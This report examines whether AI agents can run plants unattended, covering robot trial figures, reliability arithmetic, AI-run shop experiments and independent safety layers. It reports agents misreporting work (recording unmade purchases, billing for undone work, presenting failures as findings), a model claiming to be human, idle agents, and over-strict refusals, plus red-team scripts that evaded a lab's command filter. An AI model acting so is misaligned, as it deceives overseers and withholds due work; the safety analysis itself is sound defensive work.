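### The best industrial results of 2026

Some robots now perform well for hours. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that its model ran for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy in a warehouse where the robotics company Ultra packs customer orders. Remote staff stepped in when the model struggled. If autonomy is measured as a share of time, as in Physical Intelligence's laundry trial, staff had control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the packing rate as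 165 items an hour.

The table also includes trials from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026). The trial in Le Fil Robotique used Google DeepMind's newest robot model in Apollo 2 humanoids. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Reported by | Success | Speed | Length of run |
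|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding boxes | Generalist | 99% | 12.1 seconds each | 200 in a row |
| Sorting car parts into kits | Generalist | No intervention | – | Over an hour |
| Packing orders | Physical Intelligence | 96.4% autonomy | 165 items an hour | A full shift |
| Tasks at an electronics manufacturer | Xinhua | No errors in 2,283 tasks | About 12.6 seconds each | 8 hours |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Xinhua | – | 12.9 seconds at best; a worker took about 18 | – |
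| Separating pieces of fabric | Xinhua | 97% | – | – |
| Factory trial of Apollo 2 | Le Fil Robotique | 96% | – | 200 tasks |
| Moving crates at Erlangen | Siemens | Over 90% | 60 an hour | Over 8 hours a day |

Only the seat-belt line has a direct comparison with a worker, and it sets the robot's best time against the worker's usual time. Generalist compares its box folding with that of earlier robots, which took about 34 seconds. The company times only the folding, so a whole cycle takes longer.

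These figures come from companies that make, sell or use the robots. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026), a survey of humanoid deployments, warns readers not to treat company-reported success rates as audited results. No independent audit of a factory deployment seems to be public. IIoT World lists a success rate of 99.9 percent for robots that place parts at electronics test stations, but says general-purpose work with many tasks is still in research and development.

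Separate trials can also make a robot look better than it is. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents another VLA model, points out that each trial usually starts from a carefully prepared position. In continuous work, the robot starts each cycle with whatever mess the last one left. The long runs in the table are therefore more informative than the percentages, although companies can choose which runs to publish.

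### Humanoids and purpose-built machines

The main argument for humanoids is that factories already suit the human body. A robot of similar size and shape could use the existing shelves, trolleys and workbenches, and switch jobs when production changes. A purpose-built machine needs its own design and installation, but it can then do one job quickly and reliably for years.

So far, humanoid robots are usually slower than people. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), a BMW manager says this is true of the robots that move parts at the company's South Carolina plant. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech admitted its Walker S2 is about half as efficient as a human. Tesla chief executive Elon Musk said in January that the company's Optimus robots were not yet doing material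 work in its factories, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*.

Robot hands are a particular weakness. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says the human hand has 20 to 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and most robot hands have far fewer. Adding joints isn't enough, because complex hands are still hard to control. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in DeepMind's July 2026 results, a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time, while a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom managed 40 percent with a ziplock bag and 36 percent at a screwing task. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which design is better.

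Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. The robot at Erlangen had wheels, which were enough for a flat floor.

Purpose-built machines are usually the better choice for an AI running a plant when the work is repetitive. The paint factory's AI needs a valve to heat the resin and a pump to move it, and a humanoid would do both jobs worse. General-purpose robots make more sense for irregular work, such as scraping a probe or clearing a jam. These jobs are too rare to justify a special machine, but a robot also has few examples of them to learn from.

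### What operators notice and never write down

Experienced operators use information that no sensor records. Someone who has run the tank for years may hear the stirrer straining before the resin visibly thickens, or smell resin scorching on the tank wall. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. An AI that learns only from manuals and sensor logs will miss it.

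People doing the job would shake each bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap, but Zhu and colleagues dropped both steps from the bag-packing trial. Shaking was too fast to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and the model had trouble repeating a motion because it has no memory of its earlier movements. Curling the bag took too much dexterity.

Better sensors and more data will probably capture much of this knowledge. A straining stirrer draws more current, which is easy to measure, and a microphone can record its sound. A model can also learn a skill from recordings without anyone describing it. Generalist reports that GEN-1 sometimes shakes a bag to settle an object, although nobody specifically trained it to. The robot maker Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without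 the company's recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

The case for slower progress rests partly on rare events. If a particular pump fails once every two years, ten years of recordings contain five examples, perhaps from before and after a major repair. The recordings also have to include the right signal. A camera can show an operator walking over to a valve without revealing that a smell prompted it. Similarly, a film of someone tightening a bolt doesn't measure the force in their fingers. Some knowledge is also local, such as which of two identical pumps has always been noisy.

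Models will probably first learn the skills that workers repeat hundreds of times a day, since these produce plenty of data and each attempt visibly succeeds or fails. Knowledge of rare faults will probably take much longer to acquire, and it matters most when a plant is running without its usual operators.

### Using human hands

An AI can avoid much of this gap by telling people what to do. A worker can open an awkward bag or scrape resin off a probe without thousands of demonstrations, and can adjust as the material moves. Some laboratories already work this way, as Ginkgo and Tetsuwan did in their trials. The AI then depends more on giving good instructions and getting good reports back than on a robot's dexterity.

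Having workers carry out the plan doesn't correct errors in it. If the AI has the wrong value for the tank's heat loss and tells a worker how far to open the steam valve, the resin will overheat just as it would with an automatic valve. Workers also follow instructions differently. One may stir for a minute and another for two, and an AI that receives only the word "done" may attribute the difference in results to the resin.

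The worker's tacit knowledge helps only if it reaches the AI. Someone sent to read the thermometer may notice that the resin smells burnt, but can't report it on a form that only has a box for the temperature. People are also too slow for some processes and can't safely reach inside a moving machine, so the AI would still need automatic equipment for those jobs. It would also need to know when an instruction might put the worker in danger.

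## How reliable the AI must be to run unattended

An AI in charge of a plant makes many decisions, whether machines or people carry them out. Getting 99 out of 100 right may be good enough if someone is there to correct the other one. If nobody is there, the owner has to know how often the AI goes wrong, how long each problem lasts and how much damage each one can do.

### How small error rates add up

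Suppose a batch of paint takes n steps, such as weighing an ingredient, opening a valve or changing a set point. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and any one error ruins the batch, then:

chance of a good batch = pⁿ

If each step has an independent 99 percent chance of success and any error ends the run, an AI has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing 100 steps. To have a 99 percent chance of finishing 1,000 steps, it can make only about one error per 100,000 steps on average.

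| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Each additional nine allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real errors often come in clusters. If resin cakes onto the temperature probe, every later decision that uses the reading may be wrong. At the same average error rate, clustering lets more batches finish without any error than the formula predicts, but the batches that do have errors tend to go badly wrong.

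### Catching errors and trying again

The formula is too pessimistic if the AI can notice a failed step and repeat it. Suppose a check detects a failure with probability d, and the AI then tries once more:

chance that a step succeeds = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.99, an AI that cannot detect and retry failures has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. With a check that catches nine failures in ten and one retry per step, each step succeeds with probability 0.9989, and the chance of completing all 100 rises to 90 percent. Allowing unlimited retries adds less than one percentage point, because one failure in ten still goes unnoticed. A perfect check with a single retry raises the chance to 99 percent. Once the AI can retry a failed step, a more accurate check therefore helps more than additional retries.

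This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. At Genentech it was less likely to, because Claude stirred up more bubbles each time it retried in the same well.

Retrying is also useless when a step can't be undone. Suppose that 5 of the 100 steps add ingredients that can't be removed, and that the other 95 have a perfect check and one retry. Those 95 steps all succeed in 99 percent of batches, but the five additions all succeed in only 95 percent (0.99⁵), so the additions cause more than four fifths of the ruined batches.

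These five steps need a check before the AI acts. If a second scale or a person stopped nine in ten wrong additions, the risk from the five steps would fall from 4.9 to about 0.5 percent. An owner could reasonably let the AI handle the other 95 steps alone and require approval for these five.

### A five-minute stop and an eight-hour stop

Many errors ruin nothing and simply stop the line. Engineers measure the effect of stops as availability, the share of time for which equipment is able to run:

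availability = running time between stops / (running time between stops + repair time)

Repair time includes waiting for someone to arrive. Suppose the paint factory's packing line runs for four hours on average before a can jams, and an attendant clears the jam in five minutes. The line is then available for 240 of every 245 minutes, or 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose the last shift leaves at 10 p.m. and the next one arrives at 6 a.m. The first jam of the night stops the line until morning. If jams happen at random, the average running time is:

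4 × (1 − e^(−8/4)) = 3.5 hours

Without an attendant, the same line with the same jams runs for 43 percent of the night and has about a one in seven chance of still running at 6 a.m. To match the 98 percent it achieves with an attendant, it would have to run about 200 hours between jams, fifty times as long as it does now.

Remote staff can shorten the wait when the AI only needs guidance, as they did in Physical Intelligence's warehouse trial. They can't remove a crushed can unless the site has a robot able to do it. If resin thickens in the pipes during the wait, the repair also takes longer.

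### The threshold in a warehouse

Markus Wulfmeier is chief scientist at Nomagic, a Polish-American company that makes warehouse robots. In an interview for *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026), he said that training in simulation and on human demonstrations can bring a robot model to about 80 percent accuracy on a fairly wide range of tasks, but that this is basically useless in a real warehouse. He said that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs human help even once an hour.

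Physical Intelligence's robot is reported to handle 165 items an hour. At that rate, 80 percent accuracy would mean 33 failures an hour, and reducing that to one an hour would require 99.4 percent accuracy. At 99.9 percent, which Nomagic's chief executive calls "the cost of being allowed in the building", the robot would fail about once every six hours. It would have only about a 27 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure, so it matters whether it can put a difficult item aside and carry on.

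Even if a robot needs help only once an hour, someone has to be available all the time to provide it. The staffing cost per robot depends on how many robots one person can supervise.

Nomagic says its vision-language-action model doesn't reach 99.9 percent on its own, and that no other company's does in customers' warehouses either. Nomagic's older, conventional software catches the model's errors and enforces safety limits. According to the company, adding the model roughly halved the number of times robots needed help because of their own mistakes. The Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron now runs the robots autonomously at night and on Sundays. This is progress, but Nomagic doesn't give the rate before or after the change, so it's unclear how many hours the robots can work without help.

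### Proving that a failure is rare

A system that has never failed may just not have run for long enough. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, then:

chance of no failure in T hours = e^(−λT)

If an AI fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures are independent, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, an owner can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/T. At that confidence level, an eight-hour demonstration without a failure rules out only rates above about one failure every 2.7 hours.

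The rule also applies to separate attempts. It gives the 7 percent limit for QuEra's 43 unplanned recoveries, since 3/43 is about 0.07. Xinhua reported 2,283 error-free tasks at an electronics manufacturer. That rules out error rates above about 1 in 760, which is not quite enough to demonstrate 99.9 percent success.

The tests needed to show that dangerous failures are rare enough are impractically long. Safety standards commonly require that protective equipment fail dangerously less than once per million hours. Showing this takes about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

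A fleet can collect the hours faster. A thousand identical tanks would reach three million hours in about four months. But the tanks have to be alike in every relevant way, and data from a thousand tanks of thin varnish are of little use in judging one that holds sticky resin. None of the tanks would be old enough to show the effects of ten years of wear. Copies of the same AI may also make the same mistake in the same situation, so a rare event such as a network failure could cause the same failure at many sites at once. Updating the model changes the system being tested, so strictly speaking the count of hours starts again.

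Fleet data is much better for measuring small, frequent failures. Nomagic's robots make two million picks a month for the fashion company Zalando alone, plenty to estimate how often they drop a parcel.

Simulation can cheaply supply millions of hours of operation, but it only tests the failures that someone has modelled. It is more useful for testing how the AI handles one known danger. Suppose a steam valve sticks open once every 10,000 hours. If the AI handles 300 simulated cases without a mistake, it probably fails in less than 1 percent of such cases. Stuck valves would then probably cause less than one accident per million hours, and the test took 300 trials instead of three million hours of operation. This result holds only if the simulation is accurate and the valve really sticks that rarely. Wulfmeier, who worked extensively on simulation at Google DeepMind, still uses it but doubts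 that it can close the remaining gap in reliability at a reasonable cost.

### Shops run by AI agents

Some of the best public evidence of how general AI agents behave over weeks or months comes from trials in which they run small businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

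The shop lost money. Claudius ignored a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee questioned its staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. During parts of two days, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

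In the second phase, which Anthropic reported that December under the same title, newer models mostly eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. In the retry formula, d is low when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

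By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000, but its *Safety Report* (2025) says none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Delays in human help also caused trouble. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, one agent began writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. An agent running a plant might have to wait until morning for a reply.

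Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, now thinks humans couldn't run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than AI. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that agents do best in simple operations. About 25 journalists at Fortune had just tested another Andon Labs agent by giving it dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

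### Andon Market and its successors

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that it predicted it would do so within three months. Luna chose the products, prices, suppliers and staff, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It soon made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large unnecessary orders, including the excess candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

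After five months, $60,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, also reports that Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but felt that he was almost running the store himself. He sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

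Luna's decision to dismiss an employee exposed a problem with the AI's memory. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself. People reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, cites the episode as an example of how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt.

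It isn't clear how independent Luna is. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes it making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking for help with broken tools or strategic questions. But SFGate's reporter wrote that people still have to approve every decision. If the reporter is right, the shop is weaker evidence that an AI can run a business unattended than its publicity suggests.

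Newer models haven't solved the commercial problem. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses at the end of November 2026. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that each business started with $1,000 and that the losses exclude computing costs.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
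|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing little: it spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers it could have served because it read a delivery rule too strictly. A plant operator who judged an AI only by its number of errors could similarly end up favoring one that stops the line whenever it is unsure, so operators have to measure output along with errors.

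Agents can also be idle when they should be working. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and almost all chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Another billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done.

AI appears much more capable when it runs simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the best model finishes a simulated year with an average of about $15,500. The simulated business differs from the real ones, so the difference in performance can't be measured exactly.

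### Freelance projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index, a test of desk work that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best model still falls short on almost six projects in ten.

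The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used six models and 11 tasks. The leading models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean 65 percent of the work was usable, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They had removed one simple task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

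*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent in the November round. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A similar error in a laboratory would be to mistake the effect of a dirty probe for a discovery.

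### How much of this applies to a plant

The shop's financial results are a poor guide to how well an AI would run a plant. A shop can fail because nobody wants its products, even if the AI places every order correctly, and many shops run by people fail too. A plant's owner usually decides what to make and finds the customers. Many of Claudius's customers tried to trick it, whereas an agent that manages a tank rarely has to haggle. Plants already have the kind of written procedures that helped Claudius most, and a temperature is easier to check than a business strategy.

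The kinds of error carry over better to a factory or laboratory. An agent that records purchases it hasn't made might also record a cleaning that never happened, and the next batch would go into a dirty tank. An agent that keeps mistaking a cover for a coaster could misread a gauge just as persistently, even after looking again. Agents' difficulty in acting without a prompt matters most at night. An alarm can prompt an agent, but a slow drift that triggers no alarm may go unnoticed until morning.

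Desk tests often require original work, which makes them harder than a routine shift in some ways, but they are easier in that a person reads the result before anyone uses it. An unattended agent would make hundreds of simpler decisions without that review. A success rate per project also can't be converted into hours between failures.

No published trial measures how long a general AI agent can run a plant between stops, so an owner would have to measure it with staff present. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a packing line runs at least 200 hours between stops on average takes 600 hours, or 25 days, without a stop. Most factories could run that trial, but not the three million hours needed to show that the AI almost never causes a serious accident. Protection against such accidents therefore has to work even when the AI is wrong.

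## Safety systems that do not depend on the AI

Engineers who design hazardous plants assume that valves will stick, probes will drift and operators will make mistakes, so they add several separate layers of protection. A single failure therefore rarely causes an accident. These layers can also protect a plant from an AI's mistakes, as long as the AI can't change them and doesn't need them much more often than their designers expected.

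### Hazard analysis and layers of protection

The design starts with a hazard analysis. In a common method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what "more", "less", "no" or "reverse" would mean for each flow, temperature and pressure. At the paint factory's tank, "more temperature" could make the resin react faster and release heat, raising the pressure until the tank bursts. "No stirring" could leave a hot spot near the wall. The team records each problem's causes, its consequences and the existing protection. If an AI will run the tank, the causes also include a set point meant for another tank, a command that arrives twice, and a faulty reading that the AI treats as correct.

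The tank might have five layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does at the tank | How an AI could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Process control | The PLC adjusts the steam valve to hold the set point | By sending a wrong set point |
| Alarm | Warns an operator at 77 °C | By changing the alarm limit, or causing so many alarms that the operator ignores them |
| Automatic shutdown | A separate probe and controller close a second steam valve at 85 °C | By getting access to the shutdown controller's settings |
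| Relief valve | A spring-loaded valve releases excess pressure | By adding ingredients that react faster than the valve can vent |
| Containment | A wall around the tank holds spilled resin | By overfilling several tanks behind the same wall |

Relief valves and containment walls have no software, so no command can switch them off. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, notes that passive devices like these keep working even if the whole control system fails. Automatic protection is also essential where people are too slow to help, as in flash Joule heating, which takes materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

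The layers also have to fail independently. If the PLC and the shutdown controller shared one temperature probe, resin on that probe could cause the tank to overheat and stop the shutdown controller from detecting the overheating. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor safety layer for a similar reason, as the AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop showed.

### Sizing the layers for the AI's error rate

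Engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying two numbers:

accidents per year = dangerous upsets per year × chance that the protection fails when needed

A dangerous upset is one that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. Suppose the tank has one every ten years, and its shutdown system fails once in every 100 times that it has to act:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one accident per 1,000 years

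If an AI takes over and causes a dangerous upset every year, the same equipment gives:

1 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one accident per 100 years

The shutdown system works as well as before, but accidents are ten times as frequent, so owners have to design the safety layers for the AI's error rate.

One upset every ten years is a reasonable figure for conventional control. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries, doesn't let designers assume that an ordinary control system will have a dangerous failure less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One upset a year is plausible for a very good AI. If it makes 300 decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 dangerously wrong, it will cause about 1.1 upsets a year. Such an AI would probably look flawless in a month-long trial.

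An AI might cause fewer upsets than human operators do, because it can check every reading all day. But the owner would need evidence before relying on this. After T years without an upset, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/T per year. Showing that upsets happen less than once in ten years would therefore take 30 years without an upset on one tank, or one year without an upset on 30 identical tanks.

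To get back to one accident per 1,000 years, the owner could install a shutdown system that fails one time in 1,000, or add an independent layer that fails one time in ten. A narrower operating envelope might also keep most of the AI's mistakes from becoming dangerous.

Removing the operators makes the problem worse. Designers often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection that fails about one time in ten. With that layer, the original tank would have one accident per 10,000 years. If the AI causes ten times as many upsets and nobody responds to alarms, the rate rises a hundredfold, to one per 100 years.

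The multiplication is less accurate when upsets are very frequent. Suppose the shutdown system develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, and the fault lasts half a year on average before a yearly test finds it. The system is then out of action 1 percent of the time. With 100 upsets a year, the formula gives one accident a year, but each hidden fault can cause only one accident before someone repairs it. The true rate would be close to one per 50 years, which is still 20 times the original rate. Frequent shutdowns also wear out valves and give staff a reason to bypass the system.

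### Safety integrity levels and learned controllers

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below it.

| Level | Failures when needed, if that is at most once a year | Dangerous failures, if the function acts more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
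| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The tank's shutdown system is at the top of SIL 1, and a system that failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed would be at the top of SIL 2. If an AI caused several upsets a year, the shutdown system would also move from the middle column to the right-hand one, and engineers would have to assess it again by a different measure.

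To earn a level, a safety function must have a low failure rate, and its developers must follow the standard's requirements for software development. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often from experience with many similar devices. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, and it fails every time the same conditions occur. Developers therefore have to write down what the function must do, trace each requirement to the code, test it, and control every later change.

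A rule such as "close the valve above 85 °C" is straightforward to verify, but a learned controller is much harder to verify because its developers define its behaviour through examples or a score, and no part of the network corresponds to that rule. Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, and the network may behave differently on the rest. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests after any retraining. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

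Engineers may be able to certify small networks, for example by proving that a controller with two inputs and one output always keeps that output within a safe range. *Safe-SDL* notes that such proofs exist for restricted kinds of network but don't yet scale to the large models that plan laboratory work. It recommends instead proving that a small safety component is correct and relying on it to contain the planner's mistakes.

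For most plants, the practical approach is for the owner to certify an independent shutdown system and treat the AI as an unreliable device that will sometimes trigger it. The owner can then update the AI without recertifying the shutdown system, but has to check that the new version doesn't cause more upsets than the design allows for.

### Safe-SDL's operating limits

A shutdown system acts after a process has gone wrong. Researchers have also designed checks that block an AI agent's bad commands before they reach the equipment, as the Toronto laboratory's software did for its chemistry agent.

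In *Safe-SDL*, the operating envelope is a list of inequalities that a computer can check. For the tank, it might include:

T − 75 ≤ 0 and 65 − T ≤ 0

T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. Other inequalities could cover pressure, stock levels, the distance between a robot and a person, or chemicals that must not come into contact.

A fixed limit can act too late, because a tank that is heating quickly may overshoot even after the steam stops. Safe-SDL therefore adds a control barrier function, which restricts the process more tightly as it approaches the limit. A simple version for the tank is:

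permitted temperature rise per minute = 0.1 × (75 − T)

The resin is allowed to warm by at most 1 degree per minute at 65 °C, 0.1 at 74 °C, and not at all at 75 °C. If the AI requests enough steam to heat the resin by 0.5 degrees per minute at 74 °C, the filter reduces the rate to 0.1, which is the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. The filter leaves safe commands unchanged.

The filter needs a correct measurement and a good model of how steam affects temperature. If a caked probe read 60 °C in a tank at 75 °C, the filter would permit a rise of 1.5 degrees per minute. The tank would still need a shutdown system with its own probe.

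For larger actions, Safe-SDL proposes a sequence of checks. The AI submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment and records its current state. A digital twin then simulates the whole action, including the temperatures along the way. If the simulation stays within the limits, the equipment carries out the action, and the system confirms that the result matches the prediction. In one example, an AI requests to add all of a catalyst at once. The twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the request, and the AI proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

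The paper describes this example as a documented intervention, but it leaves results from real deployments to future versions. Its evidence comes mainly from other systems that use some of the same ideas. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a working control engine with device connections and logging. The safety gate is still a proposal, and the researchers have not yet collected safety statistics on real hardware.

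Safe-SDL also suggests that a laboratory could give an AI more autonomy, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident. That record is weak evidence of safety where an accident would be serious. By the same 3/T rule, 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 1 in 100.

### Single-use tokens in a trapped-ion laboratory

The best-tested of these checks protects a physics experiment at Duke University that traps individual charged atoms with electric fields and controls them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own control programs. No command reaches the equipment without a token, a digital permit valid only for that exact command.

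The system issues most tokens automatically, in three steps:

- A program scans the agent's code for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run other software on the computer.
- A simulator runs the code without touching the equipment and lists every hardware operation it would perform.
- The filter compares each operation with limits that a person has set for that device.

The filter blocks any command with a value over its limit. If the code uses a device that has no set limits, a person has to decide whether to run it. A person also has to authorise actions that could do irreversible damage and every command to instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. The filter always blocks commands to the device that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies the atoms isn't connected to the agent, which is simpler and safer than any check on its commands.

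The agent ran real experiments through this system. It built a five-stage sequence for cooling and measuring the ions from short instructions, and needed advice at only one stage. With more help, it also controlled a second instrument that cancelled magnetic interference from the power lines.

The researchers then attacked the filter on a separate system at the University of Maryland, which had live control hardware but no trapped ions. They submitted 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get around the checks. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts and rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including attempts that spread the excess over repeated steps.

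Some attacks succeeded in other ways. Rewording forbidden code could hide it from the scan, the simulator didn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and a separate software tool could run the agent's files before any review. All the successful evasions used indirect programming tricks that never appeared in the legitimate scripts, so the researchers plan to permit only familiar kinds of code instead of banning known bad ones.

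The simulator also can't check code that reacts to measurements during an experiment. It always assumes that the light detector counts zero photons, so it follows only one path through the program. A script with 20 yes-or-no measurements could have more than a million paths. The scan tries to reject scripts that react to measurements, so the agent can't use this route for experiments that need instant reactions.

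These tests are good evidence that the filter enforces simple limits. They don't show how it would perform over months of unattended work, which Wang and colleagues leave to a future trial. The filter also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense, so an agent could run useless experiments all night without exceeding any limit.

### PUDA's reviewed drivers

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects AI agents to laboratory equipment but allows only driver code reviewed by engineers to move the hardware. The agent can choose from a list of commands, such as "dispense" or "move to position", and supply the values. PUDA checks that the command exists and that the values are of the right type and within the permitted range.

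The agent can't change a driver while an experiment is running. Between experiments, it may help write a new version, but people must review and test the code before the agent can use it. This closes the gap that the Maryland scripts went through, because the agent never sends its own code to the equipment. But it also can't invent an operation that the drivers don't offer.

Several laboratories already use PUDA to handle samples, make materials and measure devices, which shows that the design is practical. A simulator for checking whole experiments is still planned, and Ren and colleagues report no tests in which an agent tried to do something dangerous. They acknowledge that PUDA doesn't guarantee that every command is safe, and rely on range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval to prevent unsafe ones.

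### When permitted actions combine to cause harm

The main weakness of checking individual commands is that several permitted actions can be dangerous together. The paint factory's AI may be allowed to heat the tank and to stop the stirrer, but if it does both, the resin near the wall could overheat while the probe in the middle still shows a safe temperature. It could also fill two tanks to levels that are within each tank's limits, even though both rely on the same relief pipe.

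The trapped-ion system has the same problem. Several laser channels can feed one beam, and their combined power might be too high even when each channel is within its limit. A setting left over from an earlier experiment might also be harmful in the next one. Wang and colleagues make the operator responsible for setting combined limits, so the system is protected only against combinations that someone has thought of.

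Nobody can review every combination of permitted actions. With 20 permitted actions, there are 190 pairs and 3.2 million sequences of five actions, even before counting different temperatures, amounts and waiting times.

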